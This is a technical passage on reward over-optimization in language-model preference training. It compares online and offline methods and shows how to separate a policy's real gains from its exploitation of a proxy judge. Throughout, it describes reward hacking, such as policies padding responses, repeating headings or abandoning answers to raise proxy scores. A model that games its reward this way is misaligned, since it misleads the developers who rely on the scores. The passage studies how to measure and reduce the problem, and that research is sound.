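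Part of the surplus is usually exploitation, meaning the policy has learned to write responses the proxy overrates, such as padded answers. Another part comes from selecting on random noise in the proxy's scores.

Some of the surplus may also arise even when the proxy ranks responses as the gold judge does, if it gives the better response a higher win probability, such as 80% instead of 70%. Labels that always mark the response with the higher gold score as the winner can cause this, and Gao and colleagues note that their labels left the proxies miscalibrated.

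To measure the emphasis, a team can sample pairs of responses from the starting model, before any optimization, on prompts that the proxy didn't train on. Both judges score each pair. Suppose that the proxy's score difference on a pair equals $k$ times the sum of the gold difference and some independent noise. There are then two slopes to fit, and they answer different questions:

$$\text{proxy on gold: } k, \qquad \text{gold on proxy: } \frac{\lambda}{k}$$

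Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of a proxy gain that is not due to selection on noise, which equals the gold variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances. Dividing the proxy's gains by $k$ corrects for the emphasis but not the noise. Multiplying them by $\lambda/k$ corrects for both, giving the gold gain expected from a policy that had selected only for a high proxy score. Gao and colleagues used a version of this second correction, rescaling each proxy to best predict the gold model's preference probabilities on held-out pairs.

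In the invented example, suppose the offline policy trained on gold labels, the online policy trained on the proxy's scores, and the calibration pairs give $k = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. The noise correction then applies only to the online policy, because the offline policy's training never selected for the proxy's errors.

| Measure of gain (log-odds) | Offline | Online | Online lead |
|---|---|---|---|
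| Proxy, as measured | 0.62 | 1.73 | 1.12 |
| Proxy, emphasis removed | 0.41 | 1.16 | 0.74 |
| Proxy, emphasis and noise removed | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Gold | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Of the surplus of 0.77, about 0.37 was emphasis, 0.23 was selection on noise, and 0.16 came from errors that could not have been predicted from the starting model's responses. These last errors are exploitation in the strict sense. The offline policy's whole gap was emphasis. The gold lead is 31% of the raw proxy lead, but 47% of the proxy lead with the emphasis removed. With real data the split would be rougher, because the proxy's emphasis and noise may differ from one kind of response to another, and noise in the gold scores would make the estimate of $k$ too small.

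Calibrating during training is riskier than calibrating on samples from the starting model, because quality may already be falling. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words. They fitted the slope of proxy reward on true reward over the first 10% of training, assuming the two still moved together. But within that window, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476. With so few questions, the size of the fall is uncertain.

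In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using a cheap language-model judge (the proxy) to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one from another company scored the policy on a separate benchmark. The researchers don't interpret the size of the gap between the two judges' scores, because a judge with a fixed bias shifts its scores by a constant. They rely instead on the gap widening during training, which a fixed bias can't cause. This is a sound way to show that exploitation is happening, but it doesn't measure what share of a lead is real.

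### How the stopping point changes the answer

The two online checkpoints in the example lead to opposite verdicts, so the result can depend on how we choose a checkpoint. We can add a third invented checkpoint, early in training, where the online policy has the same KL divergence from the starting model as the offline policy. The offline policy stays at 65% and 60% throughout.

| Rule for choosing the online checkpoint | Proxy win rate | Gold win rate | Proxy lead | Gold lead | Real share |
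|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same KL divergence as offline | 76% | 66% | 0.53 | 0.26 | 48% |
| Highest gold score | 85% | 68% | 1.12 | 0.35 | 31% |
| Highest proxy score | 92% | 55% | 1.82 | −0.20 | none |

Choosing checkpoints by proxy score is the worst rule for judging quality, because past the gold peak it favors checkpoints with more surplus. It still describes what a developer without a gold judge might deploy. Matching at equal KL gives the largest real share here only because the match falls early, before much surplus has built up. If the offline policy had drifted further, the same rule would have picked a later online checkpoint.

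Yang and colleagues' main medical run had the same pattern. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising and reached 72% by step 600. The gap widened from 29 points to 44. On the science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak. Their proposed method leaves out a random part of the criteria at each training step. On the medical questions, its gold peak with their largest model was about level with ordinary training (31.5% against 31.2%), but its average over steps 400 to 600 was 2 points higher, so comparing only the peaks would have shown almost no gain.

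The order of two methods can also reverse during training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies with online DPO against language-model judges, and used a larger judge as the gold standard. It rated the policies in Elo points, a log-odds scale on which a 400-point lead usually means odds of ten to one. They compared a judge they had trained to reason before its verdict with the same model off the shelf. The policy trained with the reasoning judge reached the higher gold peak, 803, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge.

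A gold lead that stays positive over a long stretch of training therefore means more than one that appears at a single well-chosen step.

Raychev and colleagues fitted the proxy and gold Elo ratings separately, so subtracting a gold rating of 1,300 from a proxy rating of 1,500 doesn't give a meaningful gap. One can compare the difference between two policies' proxy ratings with the difference between their gold ratings, but only after calibrating for emphasis.

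### When the gold judge shares the proxy's biases

So far the gold lead has counted as real. Suppose instead that the gold score is true quality $T$ plus a bias $s$, and that the proxy has the same bias and an error $u$ of its own:

$$\text{gold} = T + s, \qquad \text{proxy} = T + s + u$$

The surplus then contains only the difference in $u$. If online training raised $s$ more than offline training did, the extra counts as a real gain. In the example, suppose that 0.20 of the gold lead of 0.35 comes from padding that both judges overrate. The true lead is then 0.15, or 13% of the proxy lead rather than 31%, but you could not tell this from the four win rates. A gold judge that shares the proxy's biases therefore understates exploitation, and the more similar the two judges are, the better the online policy looks.

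Synthetic experiments are prone to this problem because the proxy learns from the gold judge's labels and often has the same architecture. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes. The proxies, trained on its verdicts, and the policies were also Qwen3 models. The gold judge rated policies trained by judges that give only a verdict above policies trained by judges that reason first. In two of these comparisons, the gold gap at the peaks was 135 and 269 Elo points, which on the usual scale implies win rates of about 69% and 82%. In a small check of these two comparisons, a different judge preferred the verdict-only side in 17 of 40 pairs and 25 of 40, or 52.5% overall, with a 95% interval of 41.7% to 63.1%.

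Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive, and it is inconclusive about which kind of judge is better. But it suggests that part of the gold gap reflected preferences specific to the gold judge. Picking the peaks also inflated the gap somewhat. The second judge followed different instructions and, as a larger Qwen3 model, may have shared biases with the others.

A gold judge from another company can still share the proxy's errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language-model judges were wrong on the same pairs. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right on 91–93% of 400 benchmark pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The average correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight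 one was only 0.07. This favours experiments with a small proxy and a strong gold judge, such as Yang and colleagues', over those that use strong models for both roles. But the pairs came from a standard benchmark, not from policies trained against a judge, so the correlation on optimized text could be higher or lower.

Human labels don't automatically solve this. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers may choose responses that only appear to match what they wanted.

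### How much of the split is sampling error

A win rate $w$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$. At a 50% win rate, that is about 1.1 percentage points on 2,048 prompts, the number Tang and colleagues used, and 3.5 points on 200. The 95% margin is about twice the standard error. In log-odds, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{n\,w(1-w)}$, and the standard error of the lead combines those of both arms.

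With 2,048 prompts per policy, the gold lead of 0.35 in the example has a margin of about ±0.13, so the real share could plausibly lie between 19% and 44%. With 200 prompts the margin is ±0.41, so the gold lead could be zero and there would be no basis for claiming that 31% of the proxy lead is real. These figures treat the two arms' errors as independent, but both arms answer the same prompts, so the errors partly cancel and the margins are probably a little too wide. A better interval comes from resampling the prompts with replacement, recomputing the whole split each time, and reporting the spread of the results.

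Asking more judges about the same prompts helps less than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues had ten open-weight judges vote on the same pairs and found an average error correlation of 0.21, so together the ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. On panels of 100 pairs from one part of the benchmark, a test that counted all 1,000 votes as separate observations found a significant difference 79% of the time. A test that counted each pair once, correctly treating the prompt as the unit of sampling error, found one 52% of the time.

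A confidence interval covers only the variation that the researchers resampled. Raychev and colleagues resampled the stored results of individual matches, and they warn that this leaves out variation from choosing different prompts, sampling new responses from the same policy, or repeating the training run. Even a very large test set therefore can't replace several training runs of each arm.

### Signs of exploitation in the logs

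The clearest sign of exploitation is a widening gap between the proxy and gold scores, but a team sees it only if it runs the gold judge during training. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes reward and KL curves as the standard training dashboard, and these look healthy even during exploitation because the reward rises and the KL divergence stays within its limit. In some of the best-of-$n$ experiments in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), optimization lowered the gold score from the start, so gold evaluation should begin with the starting model.

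Sahoo and Shenk also computed a rolling correlation between the proxy and true rewards of individual responses, which stayed near zero and ended at −0.02. Their proxy never measured correctness, so there was little agreement to lose. A correlation that starts high and falls points to exploitation, while one that is low throughout points to a bad proxy.

Another sign of exploitation is a single surface feature spreading through the responses. In Sahoo and Shenk's run, the average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 over the second half of training, near the 256-token limit. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, but the share of responses containing a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. The researchers can't tell how much of this came from the length limit cutting answers off and how much from the model learning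 not to answer. Yang and colleagues found that responses late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. A gold judge can miss this too, since in one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of responses at the policy's highest gold rating opened with the same line.

A feature becoming more common in responses doesn't prove exploitation, since better medical answers may well be longer. One test is to have the gold judge compare old and new responses that match on that feature. The feature also has to be something the proxy doesn't already reward directly. Sahoo and Shenk built a warning score from citations, jargon and length, the same ingredients as their reward. By the end of training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, and almost all of them were wrong.

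A drop in the proxy's accuracy on new samples is more direct evidence of exploitation, but measuring it requires some gold labels at each checkpoint. The gold judge labels fresh pairs from the current policy, and the team tracks how often the proxy agrees. Tang and colleagues saw this agreement decline as online training went on. Accuracy on a fixed test set is no substitute. Raychev and colleagues trained policies against successive checkpoints of one judge, and the gold ratings favored the policy trained against a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy on the fixed set over one trained against a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

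The direction of the errors also matters. Yang and colleagues counted criteria that the proxy marked as satisfied but the gold judge rejected, and found the opposite error on at most 3.1% of criteria. Pure noise would produce errors in both directions. A proxy that was more lenient than the gold judge from the start would also err in one direction, so it matters whether the overcrediting grows during training.

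## Reading results where a model or a known formula is the gold judge

The most complete comparison of online and offline training under a synthetic gold judge is the 2024 study by Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They used four public preference datasets: OpenAI's pairs of summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' replies. All their models are from T5, a family of language models Google first released in 2019.

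### How DeepMind set up the two arms

For each dataset, the researchers did the following:

1. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on the human labels to predict which of two responses people prefer. This model is the gold judge.
2. They had the gold judge relabel every pair in the training data, and made no further use of the human labels.
3. They trained a 770-million-parameter proxy judge on the gold labels.
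4. They trained one 770-million-parameter policy offline on the gold-labelled pairs, and an identical one online on its own samples, with the proxy as the judge.

Both arms used the IPO loss and started from the same model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on both responses of every pair from all four datasets combined. Training on the losing responses as well as the winning ones doesn't produce an especially good model, but it does produce the intended one, whose text is close to what the judges learned from.

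The online arm ran for 4,000 steps of 32 pairs, so the proxy judged about 128,000 pairs per run. IPO's constant $\beta$ was 0.1, which sets the target for the difference between the two shifts at 5 and lets the odds of the winner against the loser grow by a factor of about 150. This uses the target implied by the appendix, $1/(2\beta)$. The main text prints $\beta/2$, but the appendix version fits the researchers' remark that a larger $\beta$ holds the policy more tightly. For the offline arm, the researchers varied the learning rate, $\beta$ and the length of the run, up to 20,000 steps.

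At each checkpoint, the gold judge compared the policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. The opponent was another policy trained online with the default settings, except that its training verdicts came from the gold judge.

In both arms the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The online policies generally won more often at the same KL, and they reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Their lead was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tang and colleagues plot the results by checkpoint but don't tabulate the leads, and they call the overall gap statistically significant without describing a test. Each win rate has a margin of about 2 points either way, so the two smaller leads are less certain than the two larger ones.

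### What the lead includes and leaves out

In this experiment, the opponent used the same online method with a perfect copy of the gold judge's preferences. The gap between the online arm's win rate and 50% is therefore roughly how much the online arm lost by training with a proxy instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the online arm peaks at 42% and the offline arm at 30%. In log-odds these are −0.32 and −0.85, so the online lead is 0.52. Training online with the gold judge would have given a lead of 0.85, so using the proxy reduced the lead by 0.32.

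The offline arm trained directly on the gold labels, so the proxy's errors did not affect it. If the online arm leads on the gold score in this design, fresh samples helped more than the proxy's errors hurt, and the measured lead understates how much fresh sampling could help with a better judge.

The offline arm's wider sweep of settings also seems to favour it. But the online arm's fixed setting came partly from earlier work that tuned extensively on summarization, one of the two tasks with a large online lead, so the online arm was at least partly tuned for that task. Helpfulness is better evidence, because the researchers did no tuning there and the lead was still large.

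Both arms used IPO, so the result supports fresh sampling, and it carries over to PPO only if PPO uses the samples equally well. The researchers chose not to study new prompts and took the evaluation prompts from the training data. The proxy and the offline policy had both learned from gold labels on responses to those prompts, and the experiment does not show which arm would lose more on unfamiliar ones.

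A smaller doubt is that the evaluation tested each policy against an online-trained opponent, not against the other policy. The gold judge compares two responses instead of scoring each alone, so its preferences may not be consistent across opponents. A policy that does better against the online-trained opponent would probably also beat the offline policy, but testing this directly would have been simple.

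Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test state-of-the-art models, but they did repeat the comparison with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as the policies grew, though on Chatbot Arena the two were already similar at 3 billion.

The most important omission for this question is the proxy's own score. The main curves show only gold win rates, so we can't calculate the proxy lead or the surplus, and the size of the exploitation remains unmeasured. There is some evidence that exploitation was possible. The judges slightly favored a response because of its position in the pair, and the researchers found that online training could easily exploit this. They caught this bias because they knew to look for it, and removed it by running each comparison in both orders and taking the difference, in training as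 well as evaluation.

The gold judge is also extrapolating when it evaluates the later online checkpoints, and its errors there may resemble the proxy's because both are T5 models trained on the same response pairs.

### Four tasks with a known formula

A formula does not have to extrapolate. It gives the right score to any text, including text that no dataset contains. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, compared offline DPO, PPO and online DPO on four tasks of this kind:

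- **Nouns:** the number of different nouns in a 50-token response.
- **Words:** the number of words the response contains from a list of 30, in about 50 words of text.
- **Distillation:** the log-probability of the text under a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, minus its log-probability under one with 125 million. Text scores well if the larger model finds it likely and the smaller one doesn't.
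- **Math:** the policy simplifies an arithmetic expression step by step. Its score is minus the total number of character edits needed to correct the steps, so 0 is perfect.

The policy had 1.3 billion parameters for the math task and 125 million for the others. All three methods started from 50,000 pairs labelled by the formula. DPO trained on these pairs directly. For the two online methods, the researchers fitted a reward model to the pairs and then kept it fixed. As in the DeepMind study, the offline method therefore learned from gold labels, while the online methods learned from a reward model that copied the formula with errors.

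The table gives the gold score at the end of training. The last two columns split PPO's lead over DPO into the part that comes from sampling with the DPO loss and the part that comes from replacing that loss with PPO.

| Task | DPO | PPO | Online DPO | Online DPO minus DPO | PPO minus online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 12 | 24.9 | 33.2 | +21.2 | −8.3 |
| Words | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.8 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
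| Distillation | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.22 | +0.14 | −0.42 |
| Math | −17.1 | −13.2 | −3.5 | +13.6 | −9.7 |

With the loss held fixed, online sampling improved the gold score on every task. Offline training lost on the distillation task even though its pairs came from the 125-million-parameter model that the policy started from, so unfamiliar text wasn't holding it back at the outset. PPO did worse than online DPO on every task, and worse than offline DPO on words and distillation. Comparing only offline DPO with PPO would therefore have suggested that online training helps on two tasks and hurts on two. The researchers found the DPO loss more stable than PPO and used it for the rest of their experiments.

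Small differences in this table deserve less weight than large ones, because Singhal and colleagues report no spread between runs. The gap of 0.2 between PPO and DPO on the words task, for example, could easily be noise. The scores are also final scores, so an arm that peaked early and then declined would look worse than it was at its peak. The scales differ between tasks, so a lead of 21 nouns can't be compared with a lead of 0.14 on distillation.

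The formulas are exact, but they measure something far from quality. One of the paper's example responses to a request for a time-tracking app begins "Data Strips Construction Instrumentation Store Video" and continues that way. It scores 40 on the noun task, one of the highest scores shown. Under the formula this is a real gain and not exploitation, because it is exactly what the formula rewards. The experiment shows that online training follows a stated objective better than offline training does, even through an imperfect reward model, but not whether the objective is worth following. Singhal and colleagues ran into that question in a more realistic chat task, with GPT-4 or a strong reward model as the gold judge. Gains under those judges had no consistent relation to scores on a separate chat benchmark.

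The same paper partly tests the prediction that Gao and colleagues made about retraining with fresh gold labels. On the words task, the researchers trained online DPO directly on gold labels for new samples, with no reward model. With about 4,000 of these labels on top of 1,600 initial ones, it scored 16.2, compared with 7.8 for online DPO with a reward model fitted once to 50,000 labels. The score also depended on how often the policy reused each batch of labels. Four passes gave the best score, eight gave 12.3 and sixteen gave 2.1, so fresh gold labels did not prevent overfitting.

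### When PPO loses to DPO

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), DPO beat PPO on 62% of prompts and the starting model on 66%, which seems to contradict the DeepMind study.

The paper mainly presents BSPO, a modified PPO. BSPO uses a language model fitted to the proxy's training data to estimate how likely each token would be in that data. If the estimate for a token is below 1 in 10,000, BSPO assigns a very low value to the text that contains it, so the policy learns to avoid text that the proxy is unlikely to score reliably. DPO won only 26% of comparisons with BSPO.

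We can compare the three results on one scale by converting them to log-odds. DPO is 0.66 above the starting model and 0.50 above PPO, so PPO is only 0.16 above the starting model, equivalent to a win rate of about 54% against it. BSPO is 1.69 above the starting model, or about 84%. BSPO and PPO are both online methods, so whether online training beats DPO here depends on which one is used.

Several details of the experiment help explain PPO's poor result. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model. The gold judge, a reward model based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, labelled 30,000 pairs for proxy reward models of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. PPO ran without a KL penalty, and the gold score fell while the proxy score kept climbing. By the end, its responses were close to the maximum length. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, plotted each arm's whole curve, so the peak stays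 visible after the policy passes it. Their IPO loss also has a finite target, whereas PPO without a penalty keeps optimizing the proxy until the run ends. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on gold quality as stopping early, so the missing penalty probably matters mainly because nobody stopped PPO at its peak.

But the stopping point may not fully explain PPO's poor results. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter proxy and GPT-4o as the judge, PPO won 51% of comparisons with the starting model after 79 steps and 47% after 158, while BSPO won 58% and then 62%. PPO may have peaked before step 79, or it may never have learned much. It also did worse than online DPO on all four of Singhal and colleagues' tasks. PPO does poorly often enough in these comparisons that its loss shouldn't count as a loss for online training until another online method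 has been tested.

Dai and colleagues don't name the judge in their DPO comparison or the data DPO trained on, though all algorithms in their main experiments share the same gold judge. If DPO learned from gold labels, it had cleaner training labels than PPO. They explain DPO's advantage over PPO by its lack of a reward model to exploit, but note that DPO still overfits its dataset. This is consistent with the rise and fall that Rafailov and colleagues found in offline training. Dai and colleagues say BSPO beats DPO because it keeps PPO's ability to explore new responses, which is also the benefit that Tang and colleagues measured.

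These experiments are compatible if online training has a real advantage that lasts only while the proxy remains reasonably accurate. The proxy's accuracy over the course of training is the most direct evidence of whether the advantage depends on the proxy in this way.

### How the proxy's accuracy falls

Tang and colleagues checked their proxy at ten evenly spaced points in an online run. At each point they took 64 prompts with pairs the policy had generated around then, and measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold judge. Agreement declined as the policy moved away from the original pairs, and the researchers think this partly explains the fall in gold score. The evidence comes from a single run, and an accuracy near 70% on 64 pairs has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the overall direction is more reliable than any single point.

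Singhal and colleagues saw a steeper decline. In most of their tasks, the reward model fitted to 50,000 labels became less accurate on the policy's samples as online DPO continued, and in some it ended near 50%, no better than guessing. Online DPO still finished with the highest gold score in all four tasks. Most of the improvement presumably came earlier, while the labels were still informative, and the nearly random labels that followed did not undo it.

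Part of such a decline in the proxy's accuracy could occur even if the proxy has learned nothing wrong about the new text. As training concentrates the policy on a narrower range of responses, two samples from it become more alike, and similar responses are harder for any judge to rank. Two results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

One comes from D2PO, Singhal and colleagues' method, which periodically collects a few gold labels on the policy's current samples and uses them to update the reward model. The updated reward model stayed well above chance and in some cases improved, while the original generally did worse on the same samples. If the pairs had simply become too similar to rank, updating would not have helped this much.

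Dai and colleagues paired each response from a PPO run with the starting model's response to the same prompt. These pairs don't become more alike as training goes on. They then separated responses whose tokens were all plausible under the proxy's training data from those with at least one implausible token. Over three runs with different random seeds, the proxy agreed with the gold judge on 72% to 76% of the pairs with plausible responses, about as often as on its ordinary test set, but on only 58% to 62% of the pairs with implausible ones. The share of implausible responses grew as training continued, so the policy was writing more of the text on which the proxy had always been weak, rather than the proxy getting worse everywhere.

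Accuracy by itself doesn't determine whether quality is rising. Suppose a small training step multiplies the probability of each response $y$ by $e^{\varepsilon w(y)}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one, where $w(y)$ is the chance that the proxy prefers $y$ to another sample from the policy. Online IPO aims for a step of roughly this kind. Let $g$ be the gold score, and let $s$ be $+1$ if the proxy prefers $y_1$ and $-1$ if it prefers $y_2$. The average gold score then changes by

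$$\Delta G \approx \varepsilon\, \mathrm{Cov}(w, g) = \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, s\,\big(g(y_1) - g(y_2)\big)\big]$$

Each pair is weighted by the gap in gold score between its two responses, and counts positively if the proxy agrees with the gold judge and negatively if it doesn't. If the errors fall evenly on large and small gaps, the gold score improves as long as accuracy is above 50%. But suppose the proxy is right on 60% of pairs, and the pairs it gets wrong have gaps twice as large as the ones it gets right. The sum is then $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2$, and the gold score falls. Raychev and colleagues make the same general point about online DPO, that it matters which pairs the proxy and the gold judge disagree on, as well as how many, because different pairs contribute different gradients.

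An accuracy curve is therefore a warning sign, but it can't replace the gold score. Accuracy would be more informative if papers weighted each pair by its difference in gold score, which requires a gold judge that outputs scores as well as verdicts.

### Newer and larger comparisons

Later papers often cite the DeepMind result without replicating it, so these citations add no independent evidence. For example, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites Tang and colleagues' experiments for the claim that offline methods degrade more than online ones.

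Studies that run new experiments have changed parts of the design, so none is a strict replication. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) comes closest, with a controlled comparison of iterative training against DPO and several of its variants. Its policies have 2.8 billion parameters. Its gold reward model has 7 billion, fewer than the one DeepMind used in 2024, so the study covers more methods but not a larger scale. Raychev and colleagues used a much larger gold judge but trained their policies online, so their experiments don't measure a lead over offline training.

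The largest policy in these studies is Gemma2-27B-Instruct, which *Humanline* (2025) trained with DPO. The paper tested a modified offline method meant to close the gap with online training. The method matched online DPO when a smaller Gemma model had written the offline responses, but not when a Llama model had. The size of an online lead can therefore depend on which model wrote the offline responses. The scores came from AlpacaEval 2, an outside benchmark that uses a language model as its judge, so they don't measure any gap between a proxy and a simulated gold judge.

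*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) uses correct answers to math word problems from the GSM8K benchmark as its gold standard. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO solved 32.5% of the problems, slightly fewer than the best offline methods, and used 46 times as much compute. With 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 58.0%, 3.6 points more than supervised fine-tuning and the largest gain of any method at that size. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. The study also ran 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each, and the only one that differed significantly from plain DPO was worse.

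The paper's explanation for the reversal is that the larger model produces enough correct solutions to learn from its own successes. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger policies narrowed the online lead slightly. The two results need not conflict, because a proxy judge can rank two poor summaries, but a correctness test can't distinguish between sampled answers that are all wrong. If the reward was the same correctness test, as is usual in GRPO training on math, there was no proxy error to exploit, and the whole 8-point lead over DPO is a gold lead.

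But the gain was narrow. The methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K and by only 0.47 points on average over three general reasoning tests, where no method's score differed meaningfully from the base model's.

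## Finding out why online training keeps its lead

A gold lead shows that online training produced better text by one standard, but developers also need to know why. The policy may learn more from responses it would currently write than from another model's responses. In that case the gain is real and should hold under a different judge, and developers may be able to get part of it offline by choosing better pairs. Or the lead may come from exploiting the proxy judge's errors, which isn't worth copying.

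Tang and colleagues found that online training also led under the gold judge. This is evidence that the lead doesn't come only from exploiting the proxy judge, although the two judges may share some errors. To look for the cause, they changed one element of the offline arm at a time and checked whether the gap closed.

### Replaying an online run offline

The researchers saved all the prompts, response pairs and proxy verdicts that an online run had trained on. An offline policy trained on this log in its original order should repeat the online run exactly, since it starts from the same model and makes the same updates. The training statistics did match to within about 0.1% for most of the run. Matching them took care, because missing a couple of batches or splitting the same text into different tokens made the two runs diverge widely.

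They then trained new offline policies on a shuffled copy of the log, which contained the same prompts, responses and verdicts that the online policy had trained on. With the IPO loss, this improved little on ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where the new policies came much closer to the online result.

So the variety of the online responses doesn't explain the lead by itself. Access to the proxy's verdicts, including the wrong ones, doesn't explain it either, because the log contains the proxy's verdict on every pair the online policy trained on. But the researchers scored these policies only with the gold judge, so we can't tell whether the policies trained on the shuffled log learned to exploit the proxy.

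As the researchers shuffled the log more, performance held steady at first and then dropped sharply. A developer who refreshes the pairs periodically instead of at every step may therefore keep much of the benefit.

The IPO loss may explain why order matters. Early in training on a shuffled log, the policy trains on pairs written by a much more trained one. Suppose it would write each response only once in a billion samples. IPO's target in these experiments is to raise the odds of the winner against the loser by a factor of about 150, and the policy can do this by making the loser 150 times rarer, without changing what it usually writes. When both responses come from the current policy, changing their odds changes its usual output.

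The result was different with the best-of-2 loss, which ignores the losing response and trains on the winner alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bo2}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

With this loss, the shuffled log gave results close to online training over the range of KL divergence the runs covered. Ordinary offline pairs still trailed, except on Chatbot Arena, where they did about as well as online training or slightly better. This fits the explanation above, because raising the probability of a good response moves the policy towards writing it, however rare it was before. But when both responses are poor, best-of-2 still trains the policy to write one of them.

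The shuffled log is a diagnostic and not a shortcut, since somebody has to complete the online run to produce it.

### Choosing better offline pairs

A developer can more easily change which model writes the offline responses. To test whether offline training does badly because weak models wrote its pairs, Tang and colleagues used policies from different stages of online training to generate new pairs for the same prompts, and had the gold judge label them all.

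| Source of the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Both from the online policy at step 4,000 | Slightly better than the starting model, and the win rate stayed low |
| Online policy at steps 800 and 4,000 | No clear improvement on the row above |
| Starting model and online policy at step 800 | Much better, and about level with the original pairs |
| Original dataset | Hard to beat |

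Training on pairs from the strong policy failed even though the responses were good and the gold judge labeled them, so neither weak responses nor wrong labels can explain the failure. The result also contradicts the theory behind IPO, which predicts that the trained policy will improve on whatever model wrote the pairs. That prediction assumes that every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data. The researchers suggest that the prediction fails because the strong policy's samples cover only a small part of what a model could write.

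Having at least one response in each pair come from the starting model helped. The original dataset has the same advantage, because the starting model had been trained to imitate both responses in each pair. Larger differences in quality within a pair did not help when both responses were far from what the starting model would write.

The table shows that offline training works best on responses close to those the policy already writes. But even the best new pairs did not consistently beat the original ones, so the table doesn't show a way to match online training. Offline pairs can be close to the policy's responses at the start of training, but the policy then moves away from them. To keep the pairs close, a developer would have to collect new ones as the policy changes, and Tang and colleagues point out that offline training on regularly updated data is effectively online training.

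### Ranking pairs is different from writing well

Offline losses train the policy to tell winners from losers, so a weak offline policy might simply be a weak classifier. One can test any policy as a classifier by counting the response with the larger shift $s_\theta$ as its choice. On the original pairs, the offline policies reached 60–70% agreement with the gold judge, while the online policies stayed slightly below 50%. With 256 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the online policies were probably no better or worse than guessing, even though they wrote better responses than the offline policies.

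The offline policies had an advantage in this test because they had trained on these pairs. But even among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate, so making an offline policy a better classifier probably won't improve its writing much.

The response probabilities show how a policy can rank responses well but write bad ones. In every arm, the winning responses in the dataset became less likely during training, and the drop was largest offline. The offline policies improved their ranking by making the losing responses even less likely than before, by a larger factor than the winning ones. The lost probability can then go to responses outside the dataset, like response C in the earlier example. In online training, the judge scores responses the policy currently writes, so if the policy moves towards a new kind of response, the judge soon scores examples of that kind.

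As policy size increased, the online lead over ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly, but the lead over training on the shuffled log shrank substantially on two of the three tasks Tang and colleagues tested. Response order may therefore matter less for larger policies, while response content still matters. The larger policies also trained for fewer steps on smaller batches, so policy size was not the only thing that varied.

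### Can verdicts on fresh samples add information?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) object in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the value of fresh samples can't come from new information, because the reward model learned from the same pairs as the offline policy. They cite the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information to it.

Under idealized assumptions, they prove that online and offline training have the same optimal policies. The key assumption is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions, so that every possible reward function equals $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for some policy $\pi$. In the simplest version of the proof, a bonus for varied responses replaces the KL penalty, and optimization is perfect. Online training first fits a reward model, while offline training fits the policy directly:

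$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi(y_l)\big)$$

These are the same problem in different notation, so $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. The online stage then looks for the best policy under $\hat r$. With the bonus for variety, that policy is proportional to $e^{\hat r(y)}$, which equals $\hat\pi(y)$, so online training arrives at the same policy as offline training. The researchers prove a similar result with a KL penalty towards the starting model, provided that the policy class contains the best policies. Neither result depends on how many pairs there are or how well they cover the possible responses.

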